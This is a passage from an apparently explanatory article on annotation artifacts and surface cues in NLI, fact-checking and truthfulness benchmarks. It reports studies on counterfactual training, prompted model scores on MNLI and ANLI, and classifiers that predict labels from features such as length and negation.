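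The lower figure is also a problem, because another study got 61.6% from the same kind of model. Mathew's hypothesis-only model may have missed many of the cues, and the training could not discount any it missed. The gain on 150 test items with negation and high word overlap, from 78.9% to 82.7%, is about six items. The paper labels its figure on how strongly to discount the cues as simulated, so that figure is not evidence for the chosen setting.

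That other study, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, had a language model rewrite SNLI's premises, as described earlier. Before training on any rewritten pairs, ELECTRA-small got 81.6% of the original and rewritten items right, but both items in only 63.5% of pairs. It therefore got exactly one item right in about 36% of pairs, which is what happens when a model gives both items the same answer. After further training on a mixture of rewritten and ordinary pairs, that share fell to about 19%.

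Further training on only the rewritten pairs and their originals lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Adding an equal number of ordinary pairs, freshly sampled for each pass through the data, reduced the loss to one point. With either method, the share of cases where the model labeled both the original and the rewritten pair correctly rose by 17.5 points, but only on test pairs made the same way as the training pairs.

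### What current scores mean

SNLI scores leave little room to distinguish between models. ELECTRA-small scores 89%, the same rate at which individual labellers match the gold label (89.0%), and RoBERTa scored 91.7% years ago. The table below gives the scores that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured in late 2026 on MNLI, ANLI and their new pairs. All the models except RoBERTa were prompted without training examples. The test did not include the strongest commercial systems.

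| Model | MNLI | ANLI, three rounds | New pairs, MNLI style | New pairs, no known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on NLI data | 87.8% | 56.1% | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 98.2% | 93.2% |
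| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% |

Three of the language models match the accuracy of MNLI's individual labellers, who agree with the gold label 88.7% of the time. The two OLMo models are half a point apart on MNLI but ten points apart on ANLI, so MNLI scores now barely distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

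A model trained on MNLI can get an inflated score because it learned the writers' habits from the training set. A prompted model's score can be inflated even if the model was never fine-tuned on the dataset. Its pretraining text may have included copies of the data. It may also associate "no" with contradiction, or vague statements with entailment, because those associations are common in the language. Results on the new pairs suggest that such associations do inflate scores, since the models could not have seen these pairs and still scored higher when the cues were present.

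On the new pairs, the models scored about three points higher on average with the cues than without them, which gives a rough estimate of how much the cues matter on undamaged input. This could understate the effect, because the researchers kept only pairs whose labels every annotator agreed on, and the models were already close to 100%. The high scores on pairs without known cues also show that these models can draw ordinary inferences. An inflated MNLI score therefore can't be used to distinguish inference from cue-spotting, and it is weak evidence that a model lacks either ability.

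A prompted model's score can also be too low. Grok 4.7 scores 71.8% on MNLI, far below the much older RoBERTa, but 98.2% on new pairs in the same style. The new pairs are easier and have cleaner labels, but a model that has never trained on MNLI also cannot learn where the dataset's labellers drew the line between "probably true" and "neutral". Some models also favour one label. Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 63% of MNLI items. A ranking of prompted models by MNLI accuracy therefore partly reflects how well their default labelling matches the conventions of MNLI's labellers.

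### The same problem in fact-checking and truthfulness tests

Fact-checking benchmarks are similar to NLI datasets, with a claim as the hypothesis and a passage of evidence as the premise. The third label, "not enough information", corresponds to neutral, and the dataset maker has to decide what evidence to show with it. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested how much that decision matters, using SciFact, a set of scientific claims. They trained the same kinds of model on versions of the dataset that differed only in the evidence for the third label.

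Models trained with a fixed placeholder as their only example of insufficient evidence recognised the placeholder perfectly, with an F1 of 1.000. When the evidence was on topic but did not settle the claim, their F1 was 0.000. This happened in all 15 training runs, across three kinds of model. The placeholder is deliberately crude, but training with unrelated passages, a more realistic choice, also gave poor results. A model trained that way recognised 22% of 54 related-but-insufficient examples that people had checked, while one trained on a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence recognised 92%.

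Fine-tuning on placeholders also made Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, much worse at recognising those 54 examples. Qiu and colleagues found that it recognised 96% of them with prompting alone, partly because it overused the label, and 1% after fine-tuning.

TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, now has them choose between a true and a false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked the correct answer with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Negation was the most predictive feature, which is partly legitimate because the questions are about misconceptions and the true answer is often "no". In another benchmark, HaluEval QA, the false answers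 average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so length alone is almost enough to tell them apart.

They then removed the TruthfulQA questions that contributed most to these cues, leaving 476 of 790. To test whether the cues affect what models learn, they trained classifiers on the full and cleaned sets and tested them on 131 new questions whose false answers had the cues that usually mark true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 27% after training on the full set and 45% after training on the cleaned set. On 131 ordinary questions, it scored 63% and 61%, respectively.

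The six features also separate labels in MNLI and, more weakly, in SNLI. Hypothesis-only classifiers showed the opposite order, with SNLI's labels much easier to predict than MNLI's. SNLI's cues include words such as "sleeping" and "outdoors", which features based on negations, hedges and word lengths cannot capture.
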